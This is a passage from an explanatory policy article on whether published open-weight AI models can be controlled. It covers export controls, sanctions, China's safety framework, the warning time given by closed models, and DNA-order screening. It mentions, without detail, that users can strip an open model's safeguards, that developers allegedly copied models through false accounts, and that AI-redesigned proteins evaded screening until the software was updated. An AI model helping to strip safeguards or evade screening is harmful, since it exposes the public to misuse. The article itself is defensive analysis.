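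Export controls are poorly suited to published weights. US rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, and the Biden administration's January 2025 controls on model weights exempted published ones. The Trump administration dropped the controls four months later. An article in Just Security argues that controlling open models would require developers to verify users' identities, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

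*The Open-Weight Paradox* compares published weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Governments can count centrifuges, but they struggled to contain encryption. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, when US law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Copies soon spread abroad. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

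The paper argues that closing access only moves the problem to places governments can see less well, so controls should focus on computing hardware. It proposes that several countries must agree before anyone activates a restriction built into chips, and that this power should expire unless they renew it. It also proposes that companies distributing open-weight models commercially bear a proportionate share of liability for foreseeable harm. Liability could encourage them to test more carefully before release, though it cannot retrieve copies already released.

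Sanctions on developers are also indirect. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) predicted that Washington would add more Chinese technology companies to its Entity List. American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to listed companies, so being listed can make it harder for a developer to train new models. But Z.AI (also called Zhipu) has been on the list since January 2025 and still published GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

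Uren also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. These restrictions could slow the supply of new weights more than American ones could, because Chinese developers publish many of the strongest models. The restrictions would not affect copies already abroad.

China's current *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) published on September 14, 2026, also warns that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It criticises closed models too, because outsiders find it hard to audit their safeguards and users can't adjust them.

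The framework is not binding law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators could still use it as a yardstick, in an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). The interviewer noted that the framework lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. Tse and colleagues say that TC260 also wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and tell users about their security responsibilities. These measures could influence Chinese hosting sites and companies, but they don't make it possible to recall weights.

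### How much warning do closed models give?

Even if nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its release, people can prepare before it arrives. New abilities have tended to appear first in closed models, which gives some warning of what open models will soon do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

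Defenders had about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and finding and fixing flaws could take most of that time. Suppose defenders need one month to find the flaws that such a model could exploit, and software makers need three months to write and test the fixes. Owners then have one month to install them. If half of the remaining owners install the fixes each month, half of all owners will still be exposed when the open model appears. With a seven-month lag, an eighth would still be exposed, and with a four-month lag, all of them would be.

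Defenders have used part of the warning time to find flaws, notably in Anthropic's early-access programme, but owners still have to install the fixes. If they patched as slowly as industrial companies did after the URGENT/11 vulnerabilities were disclosed, only about 0.2% of owners would install them in a month. Cloud services and phones with automatic updates can be patched much faster, so a warning time that is enough for a web browser may be almost useless for a factory.

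The lag is also hard to plan around because people can measure it only afterwards. It differs between subjects, and one unusually good open model could suddenly shorten it. The committees say that Chinese developers have used false accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, a closed developer may shorten the lag by offering a new model to everyone, because others can then collect more answers to learn from. Restricting early access could lengthen the lag, but most defenders would then know which abilities are coming without being able to use the model to prepare.

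Closed developers can make the warning more useful by describing a new ability in enough detail for others to act. If a bank learns that models have begun to exploit a particular kind of old network equipment, it can disconnect that equipment while it waits for a fix. It can do little with the news that models are getting better at hacking.

### Defences that work whatever the model

Some defences make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. Once a software flaw is patched, GLM-5.3, its derivatives and human hackers can no longer exploit it. Banks can also separate their networks to limit how far an intruder gets, and keep backups offline so that ransomware cannot destroy them.

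One of the best times to catch misuse in biology is when someone orders DNA, because even an attacker who gets good instructions from a model still needs the material. Many DNA synthesis companies compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and ask about the customer if they find a match.

Screening software also needs updates. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. They had privately told the software's makers before publishing. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. This fix required updating a few screening systems rather than finding every copy of the design tools.

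Screening DNA orders still leaves gaps. Even if 19 out of 20 companies screen their orders, an attacker can look for the one that doesn't. An attacker may also split an order between companies so that no piece looks suspicious, or buy a laboratory machine that makes DNA. Tse and colleagues therefore give mandatory checks as an example of a measure that makes society more resilient.

A law requiring such checks could easily take two years to pass and put into effect. Even a seven-month lag would be too short, so governments would have to start before the danger became evident in any closed model.
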